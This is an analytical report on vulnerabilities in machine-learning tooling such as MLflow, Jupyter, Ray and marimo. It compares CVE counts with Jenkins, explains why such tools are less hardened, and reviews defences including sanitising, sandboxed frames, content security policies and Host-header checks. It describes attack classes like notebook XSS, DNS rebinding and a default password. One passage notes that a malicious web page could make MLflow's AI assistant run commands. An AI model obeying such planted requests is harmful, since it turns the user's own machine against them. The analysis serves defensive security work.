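Hosted services are also largely missing from huntr's results because huntr rejects flaws in live websites and attacks demonstrated only on a hosted copy of a program. It does so partly for legal and practical reasons, since testing somebody else's live service can harm its customers. The CVE rules don't exclude cloud services, and the credential leak in Azure Machine Learning has a CVE number. But a provider can often fix its own service without customers having to do anything, so it has less need to publish a CVE. A company that moved from its own MLflow server to a hosted one might therefore see far fewer CVEs without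 being any safer.

Some flaws, such as marimo's open terminal, do get a number, but only after attackers have used them.

The dates in the records can also be wrong. MITRE, which publishes many CVE records itself, has admitted that 87% of its recent ones have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the faulty system in 2027. Until then, the date of the original advisory, where there is one, is a better guide to whether an attack came before or after disclosure.

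## Does MLflow's high CVE count show that it is less secure than Jenkins?

JFrog used MLflow's CVE count as evidence that machine-learning platforms are immature. In August 2024, it counted 38 critical and high CVEs in MLflow over the previous two years and said that Jenkins had far fewer. Jenkins, an older open-source server that automatically builds, tests and releases software, does for ordinary programs roughly what an MLOps platform does for models. That November, JFrog compared only critical CVEs, counting 15 in MLflow over two years and two in Jenkins.

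The CVE data show that people found many serious flaws in MLflow. They are much weaker evidence that MLflow had more flaws to find than Jenkins, because the totals also depend on how hard people looked and on which parts of Jenkins are counted. JFrog nevertheless said the data easily verified its prediction that MLOps platforms would have many more flaws, because they are new and AI experts usually aren't security experts.

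### The count under different rules

Most of Jenkins's features come from plugins, which have their own CVEs. JFrog doesn't say whether it counted those CVEs or whose severity scores it used. It calls Jenkins a "DevOps server", which suggests that it counted only the core program.

The table below includes flaws of every severity, so its totals don't match JFrog's. The Jenkins figures for 2023 and 2024 come from stack.watch's *Jenkins Jenkins Jenkins CI / CD Server*, which includes plugins, and its *Jenkins Continuous Integration Engine*, which mostly excluded plugins until 2025. The MLflow figure for 2023 comes from stack.watch's *Lfprojects Mlflow*, and the figure for 2024 comes from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*.

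| Period and counting rule | MLflow | Jenkins |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024, without Jenkins plugins | 41 | 23 |
| The same, with some repeated mistakes merged | 33 | 21 |
| 2023–2024, with Jenkins plugins | 41 | 287 |
| 2026 to October, without Jenkins plugins | 19 to 30 | At least 30 |

In the second row, HiddenLayer's nine pickle CVEs count as one flaw. Three Jenkins flaws from 2023 also count as one, because in each of them Jenkins created temporary files with permissions that could be too loose.

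No single database lists every flaw, so these figures are approximate. For example, GitLab lists only three MLflow flaws for 2023, while stack.watch lists 19. The 2024 figure for Jenkins plugins may be too low, because stack.watch warns that it can miss flaws recorded under another product name.

MLflow had at least 19 and at most about 30 CVEs in 2026 by October. GitLab's list has 17 flaws for the first half of the year. Adding two that it leaves out, the upload flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) and the webhook flaw from August, gives at least 19. In October, RadicalNotion.AI's *lfprojects mlflow Vulnerabilities* counted 78 MLflow CVEs since 2022. According to the other lists, 48 of these date from before 2026, which leaves at most about 30.

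MLflow had more CVEs than the Jenkins core in the period JFrog studied, but probably not in 2026. With plugins included, Jenkins had seven times as many CVEs as MLflow even in 2023 and 2024.

### Are MLflow's flaws more serious?

JFrog's case is stronger on severity. MLflow's flaws in 2023 had an average severity score of 8.18, compared with 6.79 for the Jenkins core. Of MLflow's 19 flaws, six were critical and 11 were high. The scores come from stack.watch, which doesn't list who assigned them, and a different scorer could put some flaws in another severity band.

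The descriptions support the scores, though. One MLflow flaw from 2023 let an attacker overwrite any file on the server without logging in, and another let an attacker create an account without permission. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.jenkins-Ci.main/Jenkins-Core package* lists several Jenkins flaws from 2025 that revealed only minor information, such as the names of the machines that run jobs. To exploit many of the more serious Jenkins flaws, an attacker needs an account with particular permissions. MLflow's server has no login by default, so part of the gap in severity comes from a real difference in the two programs' protections.

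Part of the difference in average severity scores may also come from what people choose to report. Bounty hunters have little reason to report a flaw that reveals a machine's name. The Jenkins project publishes such flaws anyway, which raises its CVE count but lowers its average score.

### What bounties did to MLflow's count

Stack.watch lists no CVEs for MLflow from 2018 to 2021 and only one in 2022. MLflow already had flaws in those years, such as the unsafe PyTorch loader, which dates from an early release but didn't get a CVE until 2024. So the count stayed at zero for years mainly because few people were looking for flaws.

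Huntr narrowed its bounties to AI in 2023, and 13 of MLflow's 19 CVEs that year appeared in November and December. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-422* (2026), the record for one of the critical ones, links to a huntr bounty. Huntr was still reporting flaws in May 2026, when it submitted the one described in NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026). RadicalNotion.AI finds that 72 of MLflow's 78 CVEs have a public exploit, probably because bounty hunters have to show that an attack works.

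This is good evidence that bounties raised the count, but it doesn't show by how much. JFrog and HiddenLayer found some of the flaws in their own research. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-33865* (2026) covers two more flaws reported to Poland's national response team. A better test would compare MLflow with a similar program that had no bounty, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### How one finding leads to others

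Once someone has published a flaw, other researchers know where to look. At least eight of MLflow's 22 CVEs in 2024 concerned checks on file paths, which together with the nine pickle flaws makes at least 17. GitLab describes one of the path flaws as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-6909 and another as the same attack through a different part of the address.

Follow-up research raises a program's CVE count, but it can also reveal poor fixes. MLflow's developers can fairly be criticized for having to fix the same checks several times. Jenkins has had incomplete fixes too. In 2025 its developers restricted who could see the secrets in a machine's settings, then found that some users could still get them by copying the machine.

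### Whose flaws are the plugins'?

About 94% of the Jenkins CVEs in 2023 were in plugins. Leaving these out favours Jenkins, because MLflow includes many similar features in its main package. For example, a flaw in how MLflow loads PyTorch models counts against MLflow, while a flaw in how Jenkins connects to GitLab usually counts against a plugin.

Counting every plugin is unfair to Jenkins, since no company installs them all. NCC Group's *Jenkins Plugins and Core Technical Summary Advisory* reports that Viktor Gazdag, a consultant at the security firm, found 128 flaws in plugins and one in the core. These led to 118 CVEs, more than MLflow has ever had. Of the flaws, 68 were the same mistake, storing passwords or keys as readable text.

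A fairer count would include the plugins that most Jenkins servers need. Script Security, which confines users' scripts to a sandbox, is one candidate. On 16 September 2026, Jenkins disclosed eight flaws in this plugin, all of which a count of the Jenkins core alone leaves out. Several of them let a user escape the sandbox and run code on the main server.

### Jenkins at MLflow's age

If JFrog is right that youth explains MLflow's flaws, Jenkins should have had a similar number at a similar age. Databricks released MLflow in 2018, and it had 22 flaws in 2024, when it was about six years old. Jenkins took its present name in 2011, so it was about seven in 2018, the first year in stack.watch's figures. It had 31 core flaws that year and 25 the next.

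By this measure, Jenkins had at least as many flaws when it was younger as MLflow, which fits JFrog's explanation. The Jenkins flaws were less severe, however, with an average score of 5.86 in 2018.

The comparison is rough because Jenkins's code was already more than ten years old in 2018. Jenkins grew out of Hudson, a program from the mid-2000s. AKAOMA's *jenkins CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* dates the first Jenkins CVE to December 2011, so there are no figures for the program's early years. The 2018 total also includes some older flaws. For example, cve.yack.one's *Jenkins* has records from May 2018 for flaws that were fixed in version 2.44, released in early 2017.

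### Why a count can rise

A CVE count sometimes rises because the software has gained new flaws. MLflow 3.9.0 introduced one with its AI assistant, which didn't properly check where requests came from, so a malicious web page could make it run commands on the user's computer. The count can also rise because someone searches existing code, as happened with HiddenLayer's findings in 2024.

Better reporting can also raise a project's CVE count. In June 2026, Jenkins (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in Script Security that an attacker can exploit only if the server already has a suitable script in a particular place. Its security team looked for such a script in Jenkins and its plugins and found none that would let an attacker run dangerous code. A less careful project might have fixed the flaw without disclosing it and so had a lower count.

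These causes can also make CVE counts swing in ways that are hard to explain by code quality. Jenkins and its plugins had 389 CVEs in 2022, 32 in 2024 and 156 by the autumn of 2026. It is very unlikely that the software's security changed as much as these counts did.

### Did AI find the flaws of 2026?

Jenkins disclosed 13 flaws in its core on 2 September 2026 and 15 more on 28 October. GitLab lists nine for all of 2025. AI-assisted searching for flaws is a plausible cause of the increase, since CVE numbers were rising across all kinds of software and AI companies had begun to report flaws that their models found.

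At least eight of the September flaws in plugins involved data binding, which turns the contents of a submitted form into program objects. This suggests that someone searched many plugins for the same pattern. A language model could do that quickly, but so could a person with an ordinary search tool, and Gazdag's results show how much one person can find.

There is no direct evidence that AI caused the rise in reported flaws in either program. stack.watch does not explain the increase in Jenkins, and GitLab does not explain why MLflow's count rose from six in 2025 to 17 in the first half of 2026. Knowing who found the flaws and which tools they used would help settle the question.

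### What would make a fairer comparison

JFrog's figures show that MLflow had many serious flaws in 2023 and 2024. Attackers could exploit some of them without logging in, so anyone running an old version on an open network was at risk. The figures don't show that a current MLflow server is less secure than a current Jenkins server with its usual plugins.

The most useful evidence would be an audit in which testers of similar skill spent the same number of hours on each program and counted the flaws they found by root cause. They would also have to agree on the set-up, because MLflow with its login turned on is a very different target from MLflow without it. There doesn't seem to be a published audit of this kind for MLflow and Jenkins. NCC Group reports what Gazdag found but not how long it took, and JFrog gives no hours for its research.

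Time to repair would show how well the developers respond. It should run from the first private report to the release that completely fixes the flaw, because a partial fix can make a project look faster than it is. MLflow 3.4.0 fixed a temporary folder that any user of the machine could write to, but according to the NVD this was only part of the problem, and the developers fixed more of it in 3.11.0. Jenkins finished fixing the machine settings in version 2.504, about a month after its first attempt in 2.500. One case from each program is far too few to compare them.

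Flaws that developers don't intend to fix would need a separate category. In August 2026, OSV still listed no fix for one of MLflow's pickle flaws, apparently one of those HiddenLayer published in 2024. If the developers regard loading pickle files as a normal function, the delay is weak evidence of how fast they work.

The share of flaws that attackers have used is easier to calculate. CISA's KEV catalogue includes one of MLflow's 78 CVEs (1.3%) and six for Jenkins and its plugins, out of roughly 1,700 that stack.watch has listed since 2018 (about 0.3%). At least one of the six predates 2018, but this makes little difference to the percentage. Two of the six are in plugins, which is another reason not to judge Jenkins by its core alone.

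MLflow looks about four times worse than Jenkins on this measure, but the result depends on a single flaw. With one case in 78, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 7%, which easily includes the Jenkins figure. Jenkins also publishes many minor flaws, which lower its share because they add to the total but are of little use to attackers. The number of successful attacks per thousand servers per year would be more informative, but too few victims have reported attacks for anyone to calculate it.

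## Why is machine-learning tooling often less hardened than production software?

JFrog blamed MLflow's flaws on the youth of the field and on developers who know more about AI than about security. Others blame the tools' origins, their purpose, or the people who install them. These explanations cover two problems. One is mistakes in the code, such as MLflow's careless checks on file paths. The other is exposed installations, which strangers can use even though the code works as intended, as happened with Ray.

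The evidence about exposed installations is much better than the evidence about coding mistakes. The developers of Ray and Jupyter have published what they expect operators to do, and internet scans and break-ins show that some operators don't do it. Explanations for the coding mistakes rest mainly on CVE counts, which also depend on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities.

### Are the projects too young?

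According to JFrog, the oldest open-source MLOps platforms were about five years old in 2024. Protect AI also describes AI as a young industry, in which small numbers of volunteers maintain much of the basic code. If the tools are less hardened because they are young, serious flaws should become rarer as a project gets older.

Jenkins gives this some support, since its core had at least as many CVEs in 2018 as MLflow did at a similar age. Jupyter is harder to explain. Its rules about which notebook output to trust go back to IPython 2.0, yet its developers were still fixing XSS flaws in 2026, and not only in JupyterLab. stack.watch lists one in the Jupyter server's feature for exporting a notebook as a web page (CVE-2026-44727). Before version 2.20, the server displayed the exported page under Jupyter's own origin without isolating it, so a script in the notebook could run code in a kernel.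 Another flaw was in nbconvert, the program that does the exporting, which copied the text of one kind of diagram into the page without escaping it, as MLflow did with its failure card.

Old projects also contain new code. JupyterLab's malicious-button flaw, for example, affected Jupyter Notebook only from 2023. The age of the code may therefore matter more than the age of the project, but some flaws go unnoticed for years. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source language models and the packages they rely on. Half of the flaws in those packages had stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A package with a flaw that old must be nearly five years old, so a lack of scrutiny seems a more likely cause than new code.

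A shortage of people could partly explain the lack of scrutiny. Jupyter's security page says the project is run by volunteers, has limited resources and pays no bounties. But MLflow has Databricks employees working on it and still responds unevenly. *The Password Was "password1234". It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose* (Gopinath, 2026) describes nine security reports sent to MLflow in late April 2026 that got no reply for about ten days. Gopinath then emailed Databricks' bounty address, and that evening a Databricks employee began reading the reports. Within 26 minutes all nine were closed, with five code changes on the way.

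The reports may have been overlooked among many others. According to MLflow's *Security Policy*, the developers now close any report from a bounty platform without reading it, because so many were low-quality and AI-generated. This saves them time, but they will miss any good reports that arrive that way.

### Experts in a different subject

JFrog's other explanation, a lack of security expertise, would account for elementary mistakes that an experienced web developer would avoid, such as MLflow's unescaped error message. Other mistakes look more like the result of haste. One of Gopinath's reports concerns an MLflow command that lets users set a project's options by typing names and values. MLflow inserted both into an operating system command but made only the values safe, so whoever wrote that code knew about command injection.

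Surveys suggest that people who work with machine learning often know little about security. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 participants and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because practitioners prioritized getting the system to work. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) traces much of the problem to universities, which teach students little about securing machine learning. In a survey by Anaconda, which distributes Python software for data science, only 16% of professors said that open-source security was a frequent topic in class, and 34% said they rarely or never discussed security.

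There is similar evidence about notebooks. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) reports that Ramsingh and Verma found poor awareness of threats and too little technical expertise. In the interviews for *Bug Analysis in Jupyter Notebook Projects* (2022), all but one of the data scientists without a computer science background had started data science or Python through Jupyter. They probably had little chance to learn the habits of people who run public websites.

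But these studies mostly describe people who use the tools. JFrog's claim is about the tools' developers, and there doesn't seem to be a survey of those who work on MLflow or Ray. Much of the research also concerns attacks on the models themselves, such as planting bad examples in training data. Someone who knows nothing about those attacks could still put a password on a server. The surveys therefore help explain why people leave servers exposed, but they provide little evidence about why a developer forgot to escape an error message.

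JFrog's explanation does not fit Jupyter's developers well, because they understood the weakness in their default set-up and kept it. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* explains in detail how one user could attack another through the browser and which settings would allow it.

### One user, then many

Jiang and colleagues point to Jupyter's history. Its developers designed it for one person working on their own computer, and organisations later put it on company networks, in the cloud and on shared platforms. If this explanation is right, the tools should be especially weak at protecting users from each other.

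JupyterHub fits that prediction, even though it was built to serve many users. Its developers describe it as suitable for groups of "semi-trusted users" and warn against using the default configuration with people the administrator doesn't trust. By default, all users' notebook servers share one domain, so the browser's same-origin rule doesn't separate one person's pages from another's. A page from one user's server could send requests to another user's server with the victim's login attached.

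JupyterHub normally prevents this by letting only the owner of a server open the pages on it. But a user who can change the software or settings of their own server may be able to remove that protection, so administrators have to block such changes. The reliable solution is to give each user their own subdomain. Without this, JupyterHub "makes no guarantees about protecting users from each other". The developers note that many institutions can't easily get the domain records and certificates this requires, which may be why it isn't the default.

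Administrators can find the advice hard to apply. In *Interpreting the Security Docs*, a discussion on Jupyter's forum, one asks whether a group of semi-trusted users needs subdomains. The administrator wanted the system to be "maximally secure" but had seen other organisations do without them. A simple test had shown that one logged-in user couldn't open another's server. The test didn't rule out an attack through a page in the victim's browser, which already has access to the victim's server.

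MLflow's defaults are "safe for local development while requiring explicit configuration for production", according to its *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure*. MLflow added built-in protection against DNS rebinding and some other browser attacks only in version 3.5.0.

Machine-learning tools can be attacked even when they run locally on a developer's own machine. Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting applications, describes an earlier attack on MLflow that began when a developer visited a malicious website. The next time the developer trained a model, the attacker could obtain the model and its training data. Contrast blames a widespread belief that outsiders can't reach a service that accepts connections only from its own machine. Developers who believe this have little reason to secure such a service.

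The history explains weak defaults and weak barriers between users very well, but it doesn't explain mistakes such as those in MLflow's path checks, which would have been mistakes in any server.

### Running code on purpose

Jupyter's developers write in their security guide that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution". According to Ray's *Security*, Ray likewise "faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and can't distinguish an experiment from a malware installation.

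Running users' code makes break-ins more damaging, but it does not obviously explain why the tools' own code would contain more mistakes, and it does little to justify leaving out a login. Jenkins also runs its users' code, yet many of its serious flaws can be exploited only by someone with an account, and Jupyter requires a token by default.

Jupyter's token is also some of the best evidence that defaults matter. Jupyter's *Public Notebooks and Security* (2017) urged people with public servers not to turn authentication off. Most seem to have followed this advice, or at least left the setting alone. DZone, a site for software developers, reports that the security research group Team Nautilus found about 10,000 Jupyter servers visible on the internet, of which only 70 (about 0.7%) were completely unsecured.

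The few exceptions can still do serious damage. Jiang and colleagues mention a 2022 attack in which criminals encrypted people's notebooks and demanded a ransom. They attribute its success to misconfigured security settings.

MLflow had no login by default in 2023, when Protect AI counted 867 public servers and, a couple of months later, more than 1,000. The figures don't show how many owners had added a login, so they can't be compared directly with Jupyter's, though it would be surprising if 99% had. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers who load models also tend to rely on the framework's default security, and that some deliberately turn the protections off.

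### New features without the old protections

Machine-learning tools gain features quickly, and each new feature can give attackers another way in. Protect AI says developers in fast-moving fields such as AI often cut corners on security. If so, some new features are likely to lack protections that the rest of the program already has.

For example, GitLab lists a flaw in MLflow's feature for running jobs, which did not require a login even when the owner had turned logins on. If the owner had also enabled jobs and approved at least one function for them, anyone who could reach the server could submit or cancel jobs without a password. Corgea's *MLFlow allows Tracing + Assessments Access* describes a similar gap, CVE-2025-15381, which let users with no permissions for an experiment read its traces and add assessments to them.

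Marimo's open terminal and MLflow's AI assistant fit the same pattern. MLflow's webhooks differed slightly because the developers had restricted who could use them on a server with logins but had not thought enough about where the webhooks could send messages.

A new feature can also start out with sensible protections. Datalayer makes a server that lets AI assistants work in Jupyter notebooks, which is among the riskiest kinds of new feature. In standalone mode, the server runs without authenticating those assistants only if the user adds an option called "insecure-mcp-noauth", which is hard to do by accident.

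Fast development is probably the best-supported explanation for flaws in the code, because the advisories identify the exact check that a new feature lacked. It can't be the only explanation, because MLflow's faulty path checks and unsafe PyTorch loader were long-standing problems. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation properly for these tools by comparing the number of flaws in new and old code of similar size, after equal scrutiny.

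### Do research teams avoid security review?

A researcher can install most of these tools in a few minutes without buying anything, so the security department may never hear about them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, argue that current approaches to machine learning treat security as an afterthought. They propose security duties for eight roles, from business managers to a specialist engineer who tests the systems and responds to attacks. Assigning these duties could well help, but they do not measure how common the problem is.

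Zampetti and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 53,925 public GitHub projects that depended on one of eight MLOps frameworks. Only 1,557 of them, just under 3%, passed a filter for more serious work, which removed tutorials, examples, projects with fewer than ten stars and projects that weren't in Python. The researchers infer that people mainly use the frameworks for tutorials, personal examples and small studies. The owner of a small study has little reason to seek a security review and may have no one to provide it.

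This is weak evidence about companies, though, because their internal projects don't appear in the data. A public project can also be important to its owners even if it has fewer than ten stars.

Free software can also bypass a company's usual checks. Companies often send suppliers security questionnaires before buying software. Jupyter's developers decline to fill them in because they have no contract with its users and don't know who installs it. They suggest that an organisation running its own server should ask its own IT team. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help if a researcher set up the server without telling the IT team.

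No survey appears to have asked teams that run MLflow or Ray whether a security specialist approved the installation. Asking them would be easy and more useful than another general survey of security awareness.

### Who should secure the network?

The projects differ in how clearly they state what operators have to do themselves:

| Project | Intended setting | What operators have to do themselves |
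|---|---|---|
| Jupyter server | People who may run any code they choose | Restrict what logged-in users can do, if they need to |
| JupyterHub | Modest groups of semi-trusted users | Set up subdomains to protect users from each other |
| Ray | Trusted code on a controlled network | Keep strangers out and separate jobs that shouldn't mix |
| MLflow | Local development, by default | Configure a shared server for production |

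Ray's policy is the most explicit: "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Ray has no access controls to limit what each developer can do in a shared cluster. Version 2.52.0 added support for login tokens, but Ray's developers describe these as an extra layer of defence and still expect Ray to run on a controlled network. MLflow's security policy, by contrast, explains how to report a flaw but doesn't list the dangers that the developers consider the operator's responsibility, so people learn what these are when the developers reject their reports.

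There is a good case for leaving some of the security work to operators. A program that runs any code its users submit can't reliably detect harmful code, while the network's administrator knows who ought to have access. Certificates, logins and roles are a nuisance for someone working alone on a laptop, and the commits that relaxed Jupyter's security were meant to help such people. As Jupyter's developers put it, "security is always at odds with convenience". On a private network used only by trusted colleagues, a Ray cluster without a login may be adequate, and it seems unfair to judge it by the standards of a public website.

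JFrog replies that people don't use the tools this way. It calls Ray's requirement of a strictly controlled network "unreasonable" and says very few operators can enforce one. Ray's developers once partly agreed. In an early version of Ray's security guide, they advised against public ports but conceded that a secured network was "not always feasible", so they offered a password for Redis, a database Ray used that attackers could exploit to run code.

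Red Hat's commercial platform, OpenShift AI 3.0, has a built-in controlled network that automatically restricts traffic to each Ray cluster. Companies that use such a platform don't have to design this protection themselves, so JFrog goes too far in suggesting that hardly anyone can run Ray in a controlled network. But a researcher who starts a cluster on rented machines has to set up the protection, and the attackers in the ShadowRay campaign found hundreds of clusters where nobody had.

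MLflow's developers also relied on operators to secure their servers. In an advisory copied by Corgea, they recommended restricting access with a private cloud network, a list of approved addresses or a separate login. But according to Constantin, a writer for the security magazine CSO, a growing number of MLflow servers were directly on the internet. Reliance on a trusted network is the best-supported cause of exposed installations, because the developers documented this assumption and attackers then exploited servers where it was false.

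The developers have a stronger argument when the supposed attacker already controls the machine. They told Gopinath that the unsafe option names in MLflow's command crossed "no privilege boundary", because the person typing the command could already run anything they liked. They agreed to fix the code anyway. The flaw would be a real vulnerability only if another program built the command from text supplied by outsiders.

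Their argument about "password1234", the default password for MLflow's optional login, is weaker. Zero Day Initiative (2026), Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws, treated the password as a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without authentication. It said in February that MLflow had corrected the problem, but Gopinath found the password still in the code in April.

MLflow's developers told Gopinath, "We don't consider this a remote vulnerability." They reasoned that an owner would have to turn on the login and then ignore the instructions to change the password. Gopinath answered that this confuses the owner's mistake with what an attacker needs. Gopinath's argument is stronger, because the attacker needs only a password that anyone can read on GitHub. An owner who turns on the login has also made more effort than most and could reasonably think the server is safe.

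The developers did accept that MLflow should warn people, and version 3.12.0 shows a message at start-up if the default password is still in use. An owner who starts the server from a script may never see that message. Jupyter avoids the problem by generating a new random token, so an owner who ignores the instructions still has a login that strangers can't look up.

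## Which defences remove these flaws, and which only limit the damage?

Jupyter's random token protects a server even if its owner does nothing, but few other defences are that easy. Some defences remove a flaw completely, such as escaping text before displaying it, checking the login on every route, or storing models in a format that can't hold code. They work only where a developer or team has applied them, and many of the flaws in MLflow, JupyterLab and marimo were in places that somebody had missed. The other defences are meant to limit the damage when such a flaw turns up again, by stopping the attacker at a later step.

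### Keeping scripts out of the page

An attack through a notebook page often starts when an outsider's text becomes part of the page's HTML. Escaping that text stops the attack. If MLflow had escaped the column name in its failure card (CVE-2024-27132), the browser would have displayed the script as text instead of running it. Escaping takes a developer one function call and has no downside for the user. But it works only for content meant to appear as plain text, and a formatted table or chart has to contain real HTML.

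For these, a program can sanitise the HTML, keeping the harmless parts and removing the rest. nteract's *HTML Output*, the documentation for a component of another notebook program, describes a limit of this approach. Ordinary data tables display properly without scripts, but interactive charts made with the popular libraries Plotly and Bokeh need them. The component therefore leaves scripts off by default and allows them only inside a separate frame.

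Sanitising can also break harmless documents. JupyterLab now strips the element names that some authors used as targets for links within a notebook. JupyterLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests using headings as targets instead, and advises against restoring the old behaviour for untrusted files.

A sanitiser can't block anything its allowlist permits. Malicious buttons got through JupyterLab's sanitiser (CVE-2026-42557) because its allowlist specifically permitted the attributes that attach a command to a button. The fixed versions have a setting, allowCommandLinker, that turns off command links altogether. OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) describes it as an extra precaution in the patched versions, so a team can't use it to avoid upgrading. Developers who build their own programs on JupyterLab could also give the command linker an empty list of commands.

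Turning off command links breaks tutorials that use them and doesn't protect against other kinds of flaw. Most teams probably wouldn't notice the loss, so the setting is worth using on a shared server in case someone finds another flaw in the feature.

### Putting output in a frame of its own

Another approach is to let the script run somewhere it can't reach the notebook's controls. A browser can sandbox an iframe, which gives its contents an origin that matches no other page. A script inside can still draw a chart, but it can't read the rest of the notebook, click the toolbar or use the victim's login.

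JFrog's free extension XSSGuard does this for the HTML output of code cells in JupyterLab 4. JFrog recommends it to all Jupyter users and shows it blocking a malicious script from accessing the page. The PyPI listing for *jupyterlab-xssguard* describes version 1.0.0 as "still experimental, not for production use", but JFrog's write-up doesn't mention this warning.

XSSGuard also covers only cell output, so it wouldn't have stopped the flaws in JupyterLab's image viewer, settings file or Extension Manager. JFrog suggests installing XSSGuard through the Extension Manager, so anyone running a JupyterLab version older than 4.5.9 should upgrade first.

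Google Colab, a free hosted version of Jupyter, isolates output by default. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Colab displays rich output in iframes on separate origins. JFrog's script would therefore be unable to click the notebook toolbar. The kernel runs in a virtual machine that belongs to one account, and Google deletes the machine after it has been idle for a while.

Colab's frames don't protect a user who runs malicious Python directly. If the user has connected Google Drive to the notebook, any code in the notebook can access all the files in the Drive.

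The domain that serves the frames also matters. The traditional method is to put all untrusted content on a second domain, which protects the main site but lets one person's content attack another's. Observable, another hosted notebook service, serves its notebooks from one shared domain. Its forum reply *Iframe sandbox attribute* explains that relaxing the sandbox would therefore let notebooks read each other's cookies.

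Google (2023) describes a newer method that solves this problem:

1. The company registers its second domain on a public list, so that browsers treat each subdomain as a separate site.
2. The application opens a frame on a random subdomain, which contains only a small, fixed page.
3. The application sends the untrusted content to that page as a message.
4. The page displays the content in another, sandboxed frame.

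A program on the user's own computer, such as nteract, can isolate output without any extra domains. In *Securing Notebooks*, Kelley, a former Jupyter maintainer who now works on nteract, describes running a cell with olive-green styling in both JupyterLab and nteract. The colour spread to the menus and sidebar in JupyterLab but stayed inside the output in nteract.

Kelley credits the frame's isolation partly to its "blob" address, but that address alone wouldn't separate the frame from the page, so the protection must come from the sandbox. Kelley says that adding a single attribute, allow-same-origin, would remove the isolation. Automated tests in nteract check that no developer has added it.

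Even in nteract, a script in the output can load more code from any https address. Kelley mentions limits on outgoing connections only as an option for stricter organisations, so a malicious script could probably still send the contents of its own frame to an outsider.

### What breaks when output is isolated

Jupyter's developers discussed this approach in a mailing-list thread, *A modest proposal* (Watters, 2019), where Afshin Darian objected that users can't easily drag things into or out of an iframe. Code in the frame also can't reach the rest of JupyterLab, which makes it harder for extensions to work together.

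William Stein, who runs the notebook service CoCalc, pointed out that every frame has to load its own scripts, so a Colab notebook with 500 visible outputs would be extremely slow. Pete Blois, who maintained much of Colab's system of frames, replied that Colab saves the height of each output in the notebook file, so it can show an empty box of the right size and load the frame only when the user scrolls to it. Blois strongly supported isolation for security but said it was "non-trivial to implement".

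Jupyter widgets, which are interactive controls, need to exchange messages with the kernel. In nteract, the main page keeps the widget's data and checks every message from the frame. Some features of Colab's frames need third-party cookies, which many browsers block by default. *Collab notebook deployment*, the instructions for the image viewer xopat, tells users to allow these cookies.

The strongest objection is that isolation would break existing notebooks. In the bug report *Html outputs write over each other's contents* (Strilanc, 2022), a user complained that scripts in two cells interfered with each other. A Jupyter contributor supplied a short function that wraps one output in a sandboxed frame, and noted that JupyterLab already isolates some outputs, including some SVG images. The contributor said that isolating everything would be a major compatibility break, so it could happen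 only in a major release. Another user liked being able to update one output from any cell.

This objection is weaker now that JupyterLab's FAQ recommends writing an extension to control the notebook, rather than doing so from output. Isolation would still break some old notebooks, but a missing escape in any library's output would no longer give an attacker control of the kernel. Jupyter's developers should therefore make isolation the default in a future major version.

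### Isolating a whole page with one header

A content security policy is a set of rules that a server sends with a web page to restrict what the page can do. Its sandbox option gives the whole page a separate origin, much as sandboxing does for a frame.

The developers fixed the flaw in Jupyter's feature for exporting notebooks as web pages by preventing scripts in the exported page from using the victim's Jupyter login. The scripts still run, so charts should mostly keep working. For administrators who can't upgrade the server, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366* (2026) gives a few lines of configuration that have the same effect.

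Google considers the sandbox option sufficient for most sites. It makes an exception for sites that need protection from attacks on the browser itself or on the processor, because some browsers don't run sandboxed pages in a separate process.

The option applies to the whole page, so it can't separate one cell's output from the rest of the notebook. A policy can also ban scripts written directly into a page's HTML, which would block many XSS attacks. But many widgets depend on such scripts, so nteract allows them inside its frames.

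### Keeping strangers off the server

Marimo's terminal lacked a login check (CVE-2026-39987). The safest design checks every request for a login before it reaches any feature, and requires developers to list the few pages that don't need one. New features are then protected even if their developers forget to add a check.

Owners can get much the same protection by putting the server behind a proxy that requires a login. Sysdig recommends this or a firewall for marimo, and either would have kept strangers from reaching the terminal even before anyone knew about the flaw. The team then has to maintain the proxy and give its automated jobs a way to log in.

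Requiring a login doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen credentials, as IBM's testers often had, or a script running in the page of someone who is already logged in. But it can make another flaw much harder to exploit, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* confirms for MLflow's webhooks.

DNS rebinding needs a different check. The victim's browser sends the request to an internal server, but the request's Host header still contains the attacker's domain name. The server can therefore reject any request whose Host header doesn't match a list of its own names. This is much better than Ray's old check of the User-Agent header, because browsers don't let scripts change the Host header.

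After Kelley found in 2014 that a malicious website could connect to a user's kernel, Jupyter's developers added login tokens and checks on where requests came from. MLflow took much longer to fix a similar flaw. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026), a malicious website could use DNS rebinding to read, change or delete a team's experiments in versions before 3.5.0.

By default, MLflow now accepts requests only for the local machine and private network addresses. It also restricts which websites' scripts can contact the server and which pages can display it in a frame. These checks have some costs and gaps:

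- If the owner puts the server at a new address, colleagues get an "Invalid Host header" error until the owner adds that address to a list.
- To show MLflow inside notebooks on another domain, the documentation has owners remove the limit on frames, which lets any website embed MLflow.
- The checks are unavailable if the owner starts MLflow with certain options for other web server programs.
- An attacker who connects directly, without a victim's browser, can put any name in the Host line.

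### Protecting the credentials behind the server

MLflow now checks the address that a webhook actually reaches (CVE-2026-64849). According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, the check is in the code that opens webhook connections, so it doesn't protect features that open connections another way. A team sending webhooks to its own internal systems may also have to relax the check.

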